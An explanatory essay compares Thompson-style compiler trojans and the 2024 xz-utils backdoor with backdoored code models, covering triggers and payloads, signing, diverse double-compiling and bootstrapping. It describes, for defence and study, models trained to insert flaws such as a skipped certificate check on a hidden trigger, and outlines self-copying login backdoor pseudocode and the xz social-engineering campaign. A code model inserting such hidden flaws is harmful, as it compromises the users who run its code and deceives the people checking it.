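# Compiler trojans and the 2024 xz-utils backdoor as precedents for backdoored code models

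## What is being compared, and what is in dispute?

A code model is a language model used to write or change software, either on its own or inside a coding agent (a program that lets the model open files, edit them and run commands). Whoever controls its training can teach it to insert security flaws under chosen conditions and write sound code otherwise. Developers who try the model will normally see only the sound code.

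Software engineers know this kind of problem from older tools. Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described a compiler that secretly added a backdoor to another program and to every later version of itself. In 2024 a contributor to xz-utils, a small compression project, planted a backdoor aimed at Linux servers after spending more than two years gaining the project's trust. Other intruders have broken into software companies to reach their customers. These are all supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software or tools from a supplier they trust. Engineers responded by signing software, recording its origins, and rebuilding it to compare the results. It is unsettled how many of these checks work on a code model and, more broadly, whether a backdoored model is a new problem of trust or an old one for which the usual tools are missing.

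### Source, compiler and binary

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Rust that other programmers can read and correct. A processor cannot run that text, so a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. The translation loses most of what made the source readable, including the comments, the layout and many of the names. Specialists can still work out what a binary does, which is called reverse engineering, but the work is slow and few users would attempt it.

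People review the source but run the binary. Reproducible Builds, a project that works to close this gap, points out that anyone may inspect the source of free software, but most of it reaches users already compiled, with no way to confirm that the binary matches the source. An attacker who corrupts the build step therefore doesn't need to get malicious code past a source reviewer. The project adds that this makes the developers who release software targets for hacking, blackmail and threats of violence.

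The compiler is a binary too. In the conference talk *Attacks from Wonderland*, Magill (2024) used Rust as the example. Its designers wrote the first compiler in an older language, OCaml, and rewrote it in Rust about two years later. After a switch like that, an existing compiler binary has to compile the source of the next compiler, and everyone downstream relies on that binary to translate the source faithfully.

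SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, is meant to let a review of the source code apply to the binary too, by tracking code through every step from one to the other. One of its guiding principles is to trust code rather than individuals, because code is static and people can analyse it, whereas individuals make mistakes, lose control of their passwords and sometimes act in bad faith. This principle assumes that the binary can be traced back to source code.

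### Where a code model comes from

Microsoft describes a language model as weights, which are large tables of numbers, combined with ordinary code that uses those numbers to produce output. A training program sets the weights by running the model on huge amounts of text and adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and they contain no line that a reviewer could identify as determining how the model opens a network connection.

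Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives an example of how a code model is built. Cursor, which makes a code editor, started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor first trained it further on data that was mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted coding tasks in simulated editor sessions and Cursor updated the weights according to the quality of the solutions. The finished model can read and edit files, run shell commands, and search both the codebase and the web. A backdoor could therefore cause the model to misuse these tools as well as write harmful code.

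Developers who used Composer 2 at its launch did not know that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor left Kimi out of the announcement and confirmed its role after users spotted references to it. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base, but that figure does not measure how much of the base model's behaviour survived the later training. The episode shows how easily a developer can depend on a supplier without having heard of it, though nothing in it suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains anything hidden. As VentureBeat observed, any company that builds on open models faces the same choice, because the most capable and most freely licensed ones come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories.

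Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, written for the security company AISLE, describes other teams that skip the intermediary. They download open-weight models and adapters (small add-on sets of weights that change how a model behaves) from public hubs and connect them directly to code review, patching and autocomplete. Typically they try a model on some samples, see that the output looks right, and go ahead. Many also feel safer because they run the model on their own machines. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, an account of building a backdoored coding model named BadSeek, opens with the common belief that weights run offline pose little risk. Running a model offline can stop a company's code from leaking to the model's maker, but it doesn't affect what the model writes.

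### Backdoor, trigger and payload

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a system to serve themselves and not the user. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the backdoor then does.

When a program opens a secure (HTTPS) connection, for example, the server presents a certificate, a signed statement that ties the server's name to its cryptographic key, and the program checks it. Without the check, an attacker on the network between them can pose as the server and then read or change everything that passes. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) prints a safe and an unsafe version of such a request in Python. The safe function opens the address with the library's default settings. The unsafe one adds a line that calls `ssl._create_unverified_context()` and passes the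 result to the same library function as an extra argument. When no attacker interferes, both versions fetch the same page.

Suppose an attacker trains a model to write the safe version for almost everybody, and the unsafe one whenever the file carries the copyright notice of one company, say the fictional Halden Freight. The company's name is the trigger and the missing certificate check is the payload. (The condition is invented for illustration; Roesner and Kohno's experiments did not single out a company.) A tester at any other firm could ask the model to write a thousand web requests and get the safe version every time.

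Triggers can be harder to identify than a name. In Mada's experiment, the trigger was the Linux kernel itself, which the model recognised from file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for.

The payload can also be mistaken for innocent code. Programmers sometimes switch off certificate checking for legitimate reasons, such as when internal servers use self-signed certificates, and language models write careless code without any attacker's help. McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, notes that people may dismiss a planted flaw as a "hallucination" or as bad code. Thompson made the same distinction by intent in 1984, calling a deliberate miscompilation a Trojan horse and an accidental one a bug, but the code itself does not show intent.

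### Malware in the files, behaviour in the weights

Two different attacks have similar names. In the first, an attacker hides an ordinary malicious program in a model's files, so that loading the model runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. Microsoft treats this as a familiar risk, with malware scanners and standard security practice as the first line of defence. In the second, the attacker trains a conditional behaviour into the model's weights. The files then contain only numbers, with no malicious program for a scanner to detect. The Halden Freight backdoor is of this second kind, as are the backdoored code models that most concern researchers.

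The attacker may be someone outside the company that trains the model. An outsider can, for example, poison the training data by adding examples chosen to change what the model learns. The company may then release a backdoored model in good faith.

An attacker can also backdoor a model without changing its training data or original weights. Before a trained model runs on a phone or a server, a machine-learning compiler often translates it into a form that suits the hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered such a compiler to add a backdoor during translation. The compiled model behaved normally on clean inputs and gave the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger appeared. Inspecting the training data and the original weights would not have revealed the backdoor. The demonstrations used image and text classifiers, not code models, but they show that the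 model file people examine may differ from the one that runs, just as source code may differ from its binary.

### What a signature can and cannot settle

People who ask whether they can trust a downloaded model may have any of three questions in mind:

- Did the file arrive unaltered?
- Who made it?
- Did its maker put something in it?

A signature deals with the first two. It is cryptographic proof that a file comes from the holder of a key and has not changed since it was signed. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how signing works for models. A signing tool computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for every file in the bundle, including the weights, the configuration and any datasets. It lists the hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then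 verify the publisher and detect later changes. The check fails if an intruder swaps the weights on a download site, but it correctly succeeds if the publisher trained the Halden Freight backdoor into the model before signing, because the user has received exactly what the publisher released.

A signature only partly establishes who made a model. It identifies the publisher that holds the key, so a valid signature from Cursor on Composer 2 would not by itself have revealed Moonshot's part in the model. To learn that, a user needs a provenance attestation, a signed record of where, how and from what a file was built. Google (2023) promoted model signing but conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model, and proposed adding SLSA provenance, which lists the inputs to a build.

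The current SLSA standard deliberately does not cover organisations that intentionally produce malicious software. An early draft, *Source integrity threats*, called trust in the producer a "separate property from integrity". A later page, *Threats & mitigations*, now superseded, gave customers two possible reasons to trust a producer: an open-source project may have many engaged users who would notice bad code, or an organisation may have too much to lose, legally or in reputation, by betraying its customers. The page called this decision "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

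SLSA distinguishes between open-source and closed-source software from a malicious producer, using the example of SpySheriff, a supposed anti-spyware program that was itself malicious. For open-source software, the standard can help indirectly, because it forces any malicious behaviour into public source code, where somebody may find it. For closed-source software, it offers no remedy. An open-weight model fits neither case well, because anyone can download the whole model but nobody can read it the way a programmer reads source code.

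### The two positions

Some writers see backdoored models as a new case of Thompson's problem. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, compares Thompson's work with the group's own *ImpNet*. Thompson showed that a compiler can corrupt an operating system, and *ImpNet* showed that a compiler can corrupt a model. The post concludes that users need assurance about the whole chain: the model, the tools that compile it, the training data, and even the order in which training presents the data. Magill takes a similar view. Thompson said he could have picked on any "program-handling program" instead of the C compiler, and Magill counts AI code generators among these. The backdoor enters during training instead of compilation and hides in weights that are, in Magill's words, "just as inscrutable as binary executables".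 Magill's proposed remedies also come from ordinary software, chiefly inventories of components extended to cover models.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) belongs in the same camp. Monperrus had a coding agent write a working replacement for itself from a 926-word specification, much as a compiler can compile its own source, and concluded that model weights resemble a compiler binary because they are opaque and a third party controls and updates them. The paper recommends fixing the model version, generating code in a controlled environment, and logging everything, advice that would suit any software dependency.

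The opposing view is that weights pose a different and harder kind of trust problem, because they have neither readable source nor readable machine code. McDanel argues that a careful analyst can uncover Thompson's attack in a compiler's binary, since the malicious comparisons and jumps follow fixed logic. In a language model, the same behaviour is spread across vast matrices that combine non-linearly. McDanel considers direct inspection infeasible at present, so the paper turns to comparing the outputs of several models. The argument is short and has no experiment to support it. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) makes the practical argument that a company can always fall back on reverse engineering when it receives a suspicious binary, but not when it receives a suspicious model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* also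 calls model backdoors a "fundamentally different security challenge". Semgrep and Trend Micro sell security products, as does Magill's employer, Sonatype, so commercial interest does not favour either side.

Yona's LessWrong post *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI* shows how close the two positions can come. Yona writes that with neural networks "we face the same problem" as Thompson, but adds that a skilled reverse engineer can find and remove a compiler's backdoor because it stays in the machine instructions, and that nobody can yet do the same for a network. Yona therefore argues for mechanistic interpretability, the research that tries to work out what computation a set of weights performs. The post also gives one reason why models may be easier to inspect, which is that a backdoored compiler could corrupt the tools a defender uses to examine binaries, while Yona expects that for the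 foreseeable future no AI system will be able to hide its weights in a comparable way.

Much of the disagreement is about how readable a binary is. Magill treats binaries and weights as alike in this respect, while McDanel, Semgrep and Yona all rely on the binary being readable with enough effort. A separate question is whether a model has anything that could serve as source code. If the training data and procedure can, the Cambridge demand for provenance along the whole chain gives defenders something to check the weights against. If they cannot, even a complete record of a model's origins would not explain its behaviour.

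Thompson's compiler and a code model also differ in where they put a backdoor, and this difference does not clearly favor either side. Thompson's compiler inserted its backdoor into the binary, after the stage at which people read the code. A code model, as Magill notes, acts one step earlier, writing the source that a compiler later translates. Halden Freight's programmers could therefore catch the line that switches off certificate checking before they ship it, if someone reads the code and does not mistake the line for an ordinary shortcut.

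## How does a compiler backdoor copy itself, and how can it be exposed?

Thompson's compiler backdoor grew out of an older idea. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer running Multics, an operating system for many simultaneous users, and it had a team look for weaknesses. *Multics Security Evaluation*, by Air Force officers Karger and Schell (1974), explained how a backdoor, which they called a trap door, could survive a complete rebuild of the system from clean source.

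### A trap door that survives recompilation

An intruder can patch a program's binary without changing its source, but the patch disappears when someone recompiles the source and installs the result. Karger and Schell's solution was to patch the compiler.

Most of the Multics supervisor, the most privileged part of the system, was written in the programming language PL/I. A doctored PL/I compiler could detect that it was compiling a supervisor module, add the trap door to the binary, and omit it from the printed listing of the generated code. Because the compiler was also written in PL/I, it could do the same to its own next version. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler trap doors, which cost under $4,000. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

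Karger and Schell described the compiler trap door without building one, but they did test whether a manufacturer would ship tampered code. In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they recall planting a harmless trap door in the Multics development system at MIT and then confirming that the manufacturer, Honeywell, had delivered it to the Pentagon. Changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. It went unnoticed until about a year after their original report came out, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors. The trap door was an ordinary patch that could not copy itself, so the episode is evidence only about suppliers.

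The Pentagon required Honeywell to hand over all the source code so that the Air Force could inspect and recompile the whole system. Van Vleck, a Multics developer, says in *How the Air Force cracked Multics Security* that this gave some extra assurance but no guarantee. Unless the Air Force wrote its own PL/I compiler from scratch, a doctored compiler could have put the trap door back.

### Thompson's three steps

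Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, read about the compiler trap door in a source he could cite only as an "Unknown Air Force Document", and he built one. In his lecture, which he gave in October 1983 and published the following August, he assembles it from parts that each look harmless.

It starts with a program that prints its own source. This sounds impossible, because a program that contains its own text would seem to need a copy of that copy, and so on without end. The solution is to store the text once and use it twice:

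```
t = "(the two lines below)"
print "t = " followed by t in quotation marks
print t
```

The first print reproduces the line that defines `t`, and the second reproduces everything after it. Thompson pointed out that a self-reproducing program like this is easy for another program to generate and can contain any amount of extra code, which it will reproduce along with the rest.

The lecture then shows that a compiler's binary can hold information that has vanished from its source. In the C language the two characters `\v` stand for a vertical tab, whose numeric code is 11. When Thompson first added `\v` to the compiler, he had to write the number 11 in the source, because the existing binary did not recognise the new symbol. After he had compiled that version and installed it, he could replace the 11 with `\v` itself. From then on the number appeared nowhere in the source, and each new binary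 took it from the binary that compiled it. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen. (AI systems that help to train their successors raise a related possibility, though through a different mechanism.)

The first malicious step is a compiler that recognises the Unix login program, which checks users' passwords:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add code that also accepts the attacker's password
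    translate source into a binary
```

Anyone who reads the compiler's source will find these lines. The attacker can delete them after building the binary, but the next person to compile the source will get a clean compiler.

The last step closes this gap by making the compiler recognise its own source as well:

```
compile(source):
    if source is the login program:
        add code that also accepts the attacker's password
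    if source is this compiler:
        add both of these tests, using the self-printing trick
    translate source into a binary
```

The attacker compiles this version once, installs the binary, and restores the original source, so neither test appears in any source file.

A little notation shows why recompiling does not help. Write `c(s, X)` for the binary that results when compiler `X` compiles source `s`. Let `s` be the compiler's clean source, `G` the good binary that honestly corresponds to it, and `E` the evil one. Then:

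```
c(s, G) = G
c(s, E) = E
```

A user who downloads the clean compiler source, reads every line, and compiles it with `E` gets `E` again. If the backdoor had only the login test, the user would get `G` instead. The self-recognition test does no direct harm, but it prevents users from removing the backdoor by recompiling the compiler from clean source.

Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

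### Cox's run of the original code

For four decades, most people knew the attack only from the outline in Thompson's lecture. At a conference in March 2023, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who worked on the Go language, then asked him for it. In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) published the code with notes and ran it on an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix, a system from the mid-1970s.

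Thompson's backdoor is 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the self-copying text, much smaller than Cox had expected. It compares each line of source, as the compiler reads it, with a few fixed strings, whereas Cox had imagined something that analysed a program's structure deep inside the compiler. After the line in the login program that encrypts the typed password, it adds code that also accepts the password "codenih". It identifies the compiler by finding three particular lines in order, adds calls to its own functions after two of them, and pastes its full text at the end. It does nothing when a programmer asks to see the intermediate text that it would have altered.

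Cox compiled the same clean compiler source with a clean compiler and a backdoored one. The clean compiler, which was 10,724 bytes long, produced a binary of the same size. The backdoored compiler also produced a binary of its own size, 12,918 bytes, which shows that the backdoor had copied itself. Cox then installed the backdoored compiler, rebuilt both it and the login program from clean source, and logged in as the system's administrator with the password "codenih".

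Literal matching makes the backdoor easy to write but fragile. If a maintainer had reworded the first of the three lines, the evil compiler would no longer have recognised its source, and the next version would have been clean. If the maintainer had reworded only the last line, the new compiler would have contained a call to a function that did not exist, and the build would have failed with a puzzling error. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) points out that an attacker can reduce this risk by including many separate triggers, since one may still work after a change has disabled another.

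A mistake in an early version partly gave away Thompson's experiment. He arranged for PWB, another group at Bell Labs, to copy the doctored compiler. According to Cox's reconstruction from several retellings, the group noticed that the compiler grew each time it compiled itself, and eventually broke the copying mechanism. The compiler grew because the program added an extra byte to its stored text in every generation. It is less clear whether the group understood what it had found. John Mashey, who worked there, has described discovering the backdoor, while Thompson has said he was not sure they ever realised.

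Wheeler reported in a 2005 paper that nobody detected the attack. He later corrected this in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and warned against expecting the next attacker to make the same error, which a simple check would have caught. According to the 2005 paper, Thompson's demonstration also altered the disassembler, the tool that displays a binary's instructions, to hide the backdoor, but the 99 lines that Cox published contain no code that does this.

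Newer compilers are open to the same attack. Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler that turned "hello, world" into "backdoored!" and that persisted after Cox restored the clean source and reinstalled. *Reflections on Rusting Trust* (Goregaokar, 2016) describes a similar backdoor in the Rust compiler, which replaced "hello world" with a greeting in another language. The altered compiler produced another altered compiler from an untouched copy of Rust's source. Goregaokar called the attack not very robust, and had to use source close to the version the backdoor was written for.

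### Tampered compilers in the wild

Criminals have attacked compilers too, although the best-documented cases differ from Thompson's. In 2009 researchers discovered Induc, a virus that infected installations of Delphi, a programming tool for Windows. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), describes how Induc altered the compiler so that every program compiled there carried the virus. Those programs could then infect other Delphi installations, so Induc, unlike Thompson's backdoor, didn't need the compiler to compile the compiler's own source. Octopus Scanner, malware that GitHub described in 2020, also spread through the build process, in projects written with the NetBeans programming tool.

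XcodeGhost, which came to light in 2015, affected far more people without copying itself. Its makers persuaded developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps. The counterfeit added malicious code to the apps they built, which then went into Apple's App Store under the developers' own names. The security company FireEye estimated that it had affected more than 4,000 apps, and the known victims included WeChat and Angry Birds 2. A developer who reviewed every line of an infected app's source code would have found nothing wrong. But because the malicious code could not copy itself, rebuilding the app with a genuine copy of Xcode removed it.

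There are few reports of the full attack outside demonstrations. Wheeler's page describes one, which Mike Stute posted in answer to the question "What is a coder's worst nightmare?" Stute recalled spending days trying to remove unwanted messages from a program before finding that a former graduate student had altered the compiler to insert them. Recompiling the compiler from source did not help because the compiler reinfected itself. It also added a secret administrator password to the login program. The account closely matches Thompson's design, but it is one person's recollection, with no published code to support it.

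Attackers have a good reason not to bother with a self-copying backdoor. Cox observes that almost nobody checks whether distributed binaries match their source, and that programmers routinely run strangers' code, so there are far easier ways to attack. Goregaokar adds that anyone able to replace a widely used compiler could do comparable damage with a simpler backdoor. Wheeler counters in the dissertation that defenders already knew how to find the simpler kinds, by examining the source for planted flaws or recompiling it to expose a swapped binary. Neither method would expose a compiler that reinserted its own backdoor, and an undetected one could last for decades.

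### Compiling twice

Several plausible defences fail. Comparing a compiler's binary with its source by hand would take too long, because compilers are large, change often and rearrange code to make it faster. A program that did the comparison would be about as complicated as a compiler. Random tests are very unlikely to contain the attacker's trigger, and the tester of the Halden Freight model would have the same problem. Switching to a different compiler only changes which one the user has to trust.

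Henry Spencer outlined a better method in a few sentences on a mailing list in 1998. Wheeler named it diverse double-compiling, worked out when it is valid, and tried it. The defender uses a second compiler to check the suspect one, and can keep using the suspect compiler if it passes.

Let `A` be the suspect binary, which may turn out to be `G` or `E`, and let `s` again be its published source. Let `T` be a second compiler, from a different maker, that can compile `s`. The test goes as follows:

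1. Compile `s` with `A` and confirm that `c(s, A) = A`. This regeneration check shows that the build is repeatable.
2. Compile `s` with the second compiler to get `stage1 = c(s, T)`.
3. Compile `s` again with the result to get `stage2 = c(s, stage1)`.
4. Compare `stage2` with `A`, bit for bit.

The binary `stage1` will look quite different from `A` because another compiler translated it, and it may even run on a different kind of processor. But it is a translation of `s`, so it compiles programs according to the rules in `s`. If `A` is also an honest translation of `s`, the two must produce identical output from identical input. The third step gives `stage1` the same input that the first step gave `A`, namely `s`, so the output should be `A` itself.

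The sizes from Cox's experiment can illustrate both outcomes. Suppose that somebody in 1975 had owned a second, unrelated C compiler for the same machine. (Cox did not run this test.)

| Step | Honest compiler | Backdoored compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect binary `A` | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| `c(s, A)` | 10,724 bytes, identical to `A` | 12,918 bytes, identical to `A` |
| `stage1 = c(s, T)` | Size depends on `T`; behaves as `s` specifies | The same file as in the honest case |
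| `stage2 = c(s, stage1)` | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes |
| Does `stage2` equal `A`? | Yes | No |

The backdoored compiler passes the regeneration check because the backdoor copies itself. It fails at the end because it is not used in the second and third steps. `T` is not built to recognise `s` and insert Thompson's code, so `stage1` and `stage2` are both clean.

When Schneier (2006) explained the method on a security blog, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, many readers objected that two compilers never produce the same binary, since each makes its own choices about instructions and memory. This is true of `A` and `T`, but the test compares `A` with the output of `stage1`, not the translations that `A` and `T` produce of the same program. `A` and `stage1` both make their choices by the rules in `s`. One objector who had said the logic failed accepted it after another reader went through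 the steps again.

Schneier and Cox both describe a slightly different test, which compares `stage2` with the binary that the suspect compiler `A` produces when it recompiles `s`. This test misses a backdoor that `A` adds to the login program but not to the compilers it builds. In that case, recompiling `s` gives the clean binary `G`, which matches `stage2`, so the test passes even though `A` is still dangerous. Wheeler compares `stage2` with `A` itself, which catches both this case and Thompson's.

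### What can spoil the test

The compiler under test has to be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. Reproducible builds depend on this too. But in practice, a program's output often contains the time, a file name or leftover memory contents. Even in Cox's small experiment, the first two evil binaries differed because each contained the name of its source file, and Cox had to compile once more before they matched.

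Wheeler met worse trouble in the first public trial, in 2005. The compiler under test was tcc, a small C compiler, and the second compiler was GCC, the widely used compiler from the GNU project. The results did not match. After much searching Wheeler traced the difference to two faults in tcc, neither of them malicious:

- It mishandled certain small numbers, and so chose a longer form of some instructions than its source specified.
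- It stored a ten-byte number in a twelve-byte space without setting the last two bytes, which then held whatever happened to be there.

After Wheeler changed tcc's source to avoid both faults, the compiler and its supporting library matched exactly. The trial showed that the procedure works, but it was weak evidence about tcc, because Wheeler had also used GCC to build the copy under test.

A mismatch shows only that the binary is not what the source should have produced under the test's conditions, so somebody still has to find out whether an attack or something else caused it. Finding the cause can be laborious. In his dissertation, Wheeler thanks a colleague for help with many attempts on GCC that should have worked but did not. They eventually got a match, which showed that the method can handle a large industrial compiler. Wheeler also applied the method to two small Lisp compilers,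 one of them deliberately corrupted, and it exposed the corrupted one.

The second compiler, `T`, also has to be independent of the first. It may contain backdoors of its own, as long as they don't affect this compilation in the same way as the backdoor in `A`. If `T` also recognised `s` and inserted Thompson's code, `stage2` would equal `E` and the test would pass.

Readers of Schneier's post questioned this assumption. Developers often build a new compiler with an existing one, so two compilers that look unrelated may have a common ancestor. One reader added that a victim of such a capable attacker might struggle to find a compiler the attacker couldn't reach.

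Wheeler replies that the defender chooses `T`, can choose it after the attack has taken place, and can repeat the test with several. A compiler older than `A` is a good candidate because its makers could hardly have planned for a program that did not yet exist, though it should come from original disks, since a download may have been altered. It also helps to run the test on a different kind of processor and to reword `s` before the first compilation, to defeat any trigger that depends on its exact text. Defenders can even write `T` themselves, since it only has to compile one program correctly and can be very slow. A shared backdoor is still possible, but an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler that any tester might pick.

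The remaining conditions are mostly practical. `T` must interpret the language as `s` expects, the compiler settings must agree, and the machine that runs the comparison must be trustworthy. The file that passes the test must also be the one that people use. Another of Schneier's readers described a build that would produce a clean compiler for inspection but install an infected one that it had also built in an obscure folder.

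### What a match proves

A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source. In his dissertation, Wheeler used a theorem prover to derive this conclusion from the stated assumptions. He also extended the method to compilers built with a different "parent" compiler. In that version, `T` compiles the parent's source, and the resulting compiler compiles the source of the compiler under test.

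The test will still pass if an attacker writes a backdoor into `s` in plain view, because a faithful translation will include it. Wheeler's page gives a milder example from 2016, when programmers found that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was adding calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. Double-compiling could not typically detect such behaviour, because the maker had put it there and a faithful binary would have it too. Passing the test does give people a reason to read the source, since it shows that the binary matches it.

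A match also applies only to the version tested. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds self-copying code to the source of version 2 and deletes it from version 3. A defender who verified version 1 and reads the source of version 3 will find nothing wrong, but if version 2 compiled version 3, the backdoor may survive in the binary. Repeating the test on every release closes this gap, as does reading every change to the source.

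Thompson concluded that no amount of source review could protect people from untrusted code. Wheeler argues that everyone has to trust others for something, and that the real problem was the lack of a practical way to check. Double-compiling provides one if the defender has the source, a build that repeats exactly, and a second compiler. Outsiders can run the check and publish fingerprints of the binaries they verified, so most users would never need to do it themselves.

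### Starting from a seed small enough to read

Another approach is to avoid inheriting a compiler binary. Go does this in part. Each version of its compiler can be built with an earlier release, so anyone can start with Go 1.4, whose compiler was written in C, and work forward to the current version. Cox argues that this leaves no place for a backdoor that exists only in the Go compiler's binary, because no step requires a compiler to compile itself. However, the first step needs a C compiler, so the chain still depends on how that compiler was built.

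*Bootstrapping a C compiler* (2018), a short essay, observes that this history is long but finite, and proposes rebuilding it from the bottom. Its first program is a handwritten binary that reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes out the bytes they stand for. A person can then use that program to enter more machine code as text. Each new program makes the next one easier to write, from simple assemblers to a small C compiler and finally a full one. Software that people can build this way is called bootstrappable. The only binary they have to accept without compiling it is the first, known as the seed.

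Guix, a free operating system from the GNU project, has put this into practice. An important part of its chain is GNU Mes, a small C compiler combined with a Scheme interpreter, which helped halve the size of the binaries that Guix had to take on trust. In 2023 the Guix developers announced that they had replaced the remaining compiler binaries with a chain that starts from a 357-byte seed from the stage0 project. The seed is 714 hexadecimal digits long, short enough for a specialist to check by hand against the processor's manual. Thompson's backdoor added 2,194 bytes to its compiler, about six times the size of the seed.

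With a small seed, every stage after the first has source that people can read. They still need to read it, because somebody could have corrupted it. The method also works well with double-compiling. Developers rebuilt the Mes compiler on Guix, Nix and Debian, with three major versions of GCC, and got the same binary each time. Wheeler believes that this was the first publicly acknowledged use of double-compiling on a binary apart from his own, but he thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems share many components and all relied on GCC. The developers later repeated the test with tcc.

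Even a seed that anyone can read depends on the operating system's kernel to load it and the processor to carry out its instructions, and either could contain a backdoor. Thompson warned that a backdoor in a processor's microcode would be almost impossible to detect. Wheeler thinks double-compiling could in principle extend to hardware, but it would need a way to establish that two chips are identical, which is much harder than comparing two files. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated A2, a processor sabotaged with a malicious circuit that can be as small as one logic gate and that a single employee at a chip factory could add.

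## How was xz-utils compromised, and how was it found?

Whoever attacked xz-utils became one of the people who release the software and did not tamper with the compiler. Xz-utils is a set of free compression tools with a library, liblzma, that other programs load to compress or decompress data. Lasse Collin and a few helpers designed its file format between 2005 and 2008, and much of Linux came to rely on it. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) lists package installers and the Linux kernel among the software that uses it. By 2021 Collin was maintaining the project more or less alone, as an unpaid hobby.

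### How "Jia Tan" became a maintainer

In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Cox reconstructed the campaign's dates from the project's mailing list and change history. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the list a first patch, or proposed change, which added a small settings file for text editors. A month later Jia Tan sent another, to fix what looked like a problem with reproducible builds. Cox found nothing wrong with these patches or the next few, even in hindsight. Lins and colleagues found that in November 2021 the same account got another project, libarchive, to replace a safe printing function with a less secure one. They considered the change suspicious but could not tell whether it was related to xz.

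In February 2022, Collin merged the first patch that listed Jia Tan's email address as the author's. In April, a "Jigar Kumar" complained on the mailing list that a patch from Jia Tan was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four. In May, a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that Jia Tan had been helping in private and might take on a bigger role.

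The complaints then became harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered that he had not lost interest, but long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin replied that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

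The security journalist Brian Krebs later noticed that many of the email addresses involved had never appeared elsewhere online, even in leaked data. Cox thinks they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. If so, Jia Tan's help and the pressure on Collin were part of the same campaign.

Collin added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, and the two began sharing the address for bug reports in November. By 30 December, fourteen months after submitting a first patch, Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan published a first release, version 5.4.2, in March 2023.

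### Preparing the ground

Jia Tan spent much of the following year on work that looked routine. In March 2023, with Collin's approval, Jia Tan became the main xz contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for programming errors in important open-source projects by feeding them large numbers of unusual inputs.

In June a newcomer called "Hans Jansen" sent patches that let liblzma choose the fastest version of a checksum function at startup. They relied on indirect functions, a feature that runs some of a library's own code while the system is still connecting the program to its libraries. The backdoor later depended on these patches, though they could have been an innocent improvement.

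In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to turn the feature off when testing xz, because it supposedly clashed with one of the testing tools. According to Lins and colleagues, an automated check labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a listed contact who had contributed to xz, and approval followed quickly. The trust Jia Tan had earned from Collin therefore helped win Google's approval too. Cox thinks this request, too, may have been harmless in itself. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the xz website to a service Jia Tan controlled.

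### The release and the rush to spread it

Jia Tan added the hidden payload to the project on 23 February 2024 and released version 5.6.0 the next day. Distributions, which assemble Linux and thousands of other programs into a complete operating system, then began to include the new version. Debian added it to its "unstable" branch, which holds software still being tested, on 26 February. A day later Jia Tan started emailing a Fedora developer to get it into Fedora 40.

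On 28 February Jia Tan also sabotaged an unrelated safeguard. The build process checks whether the machine supports Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts what a program may do, by compiling a short test program. Jia Tan added a typo that kept the test program from ever compiling, so the build would always treat Landlock as missing. Cox could not work out the purpose of the change. It affected the xz command and not the library, so the attacker may have had further plans.

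On 29 February, a developer proposed removing the link between liblzma and another library, libsystemd, which would have cut the backdoor off from its target. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that the attacker hurried because this change was coming. The proposal came five days after the release of 5.6.0, so for that to be true, the attacker would have had to notice one of two brief mentions of the idea in late January.

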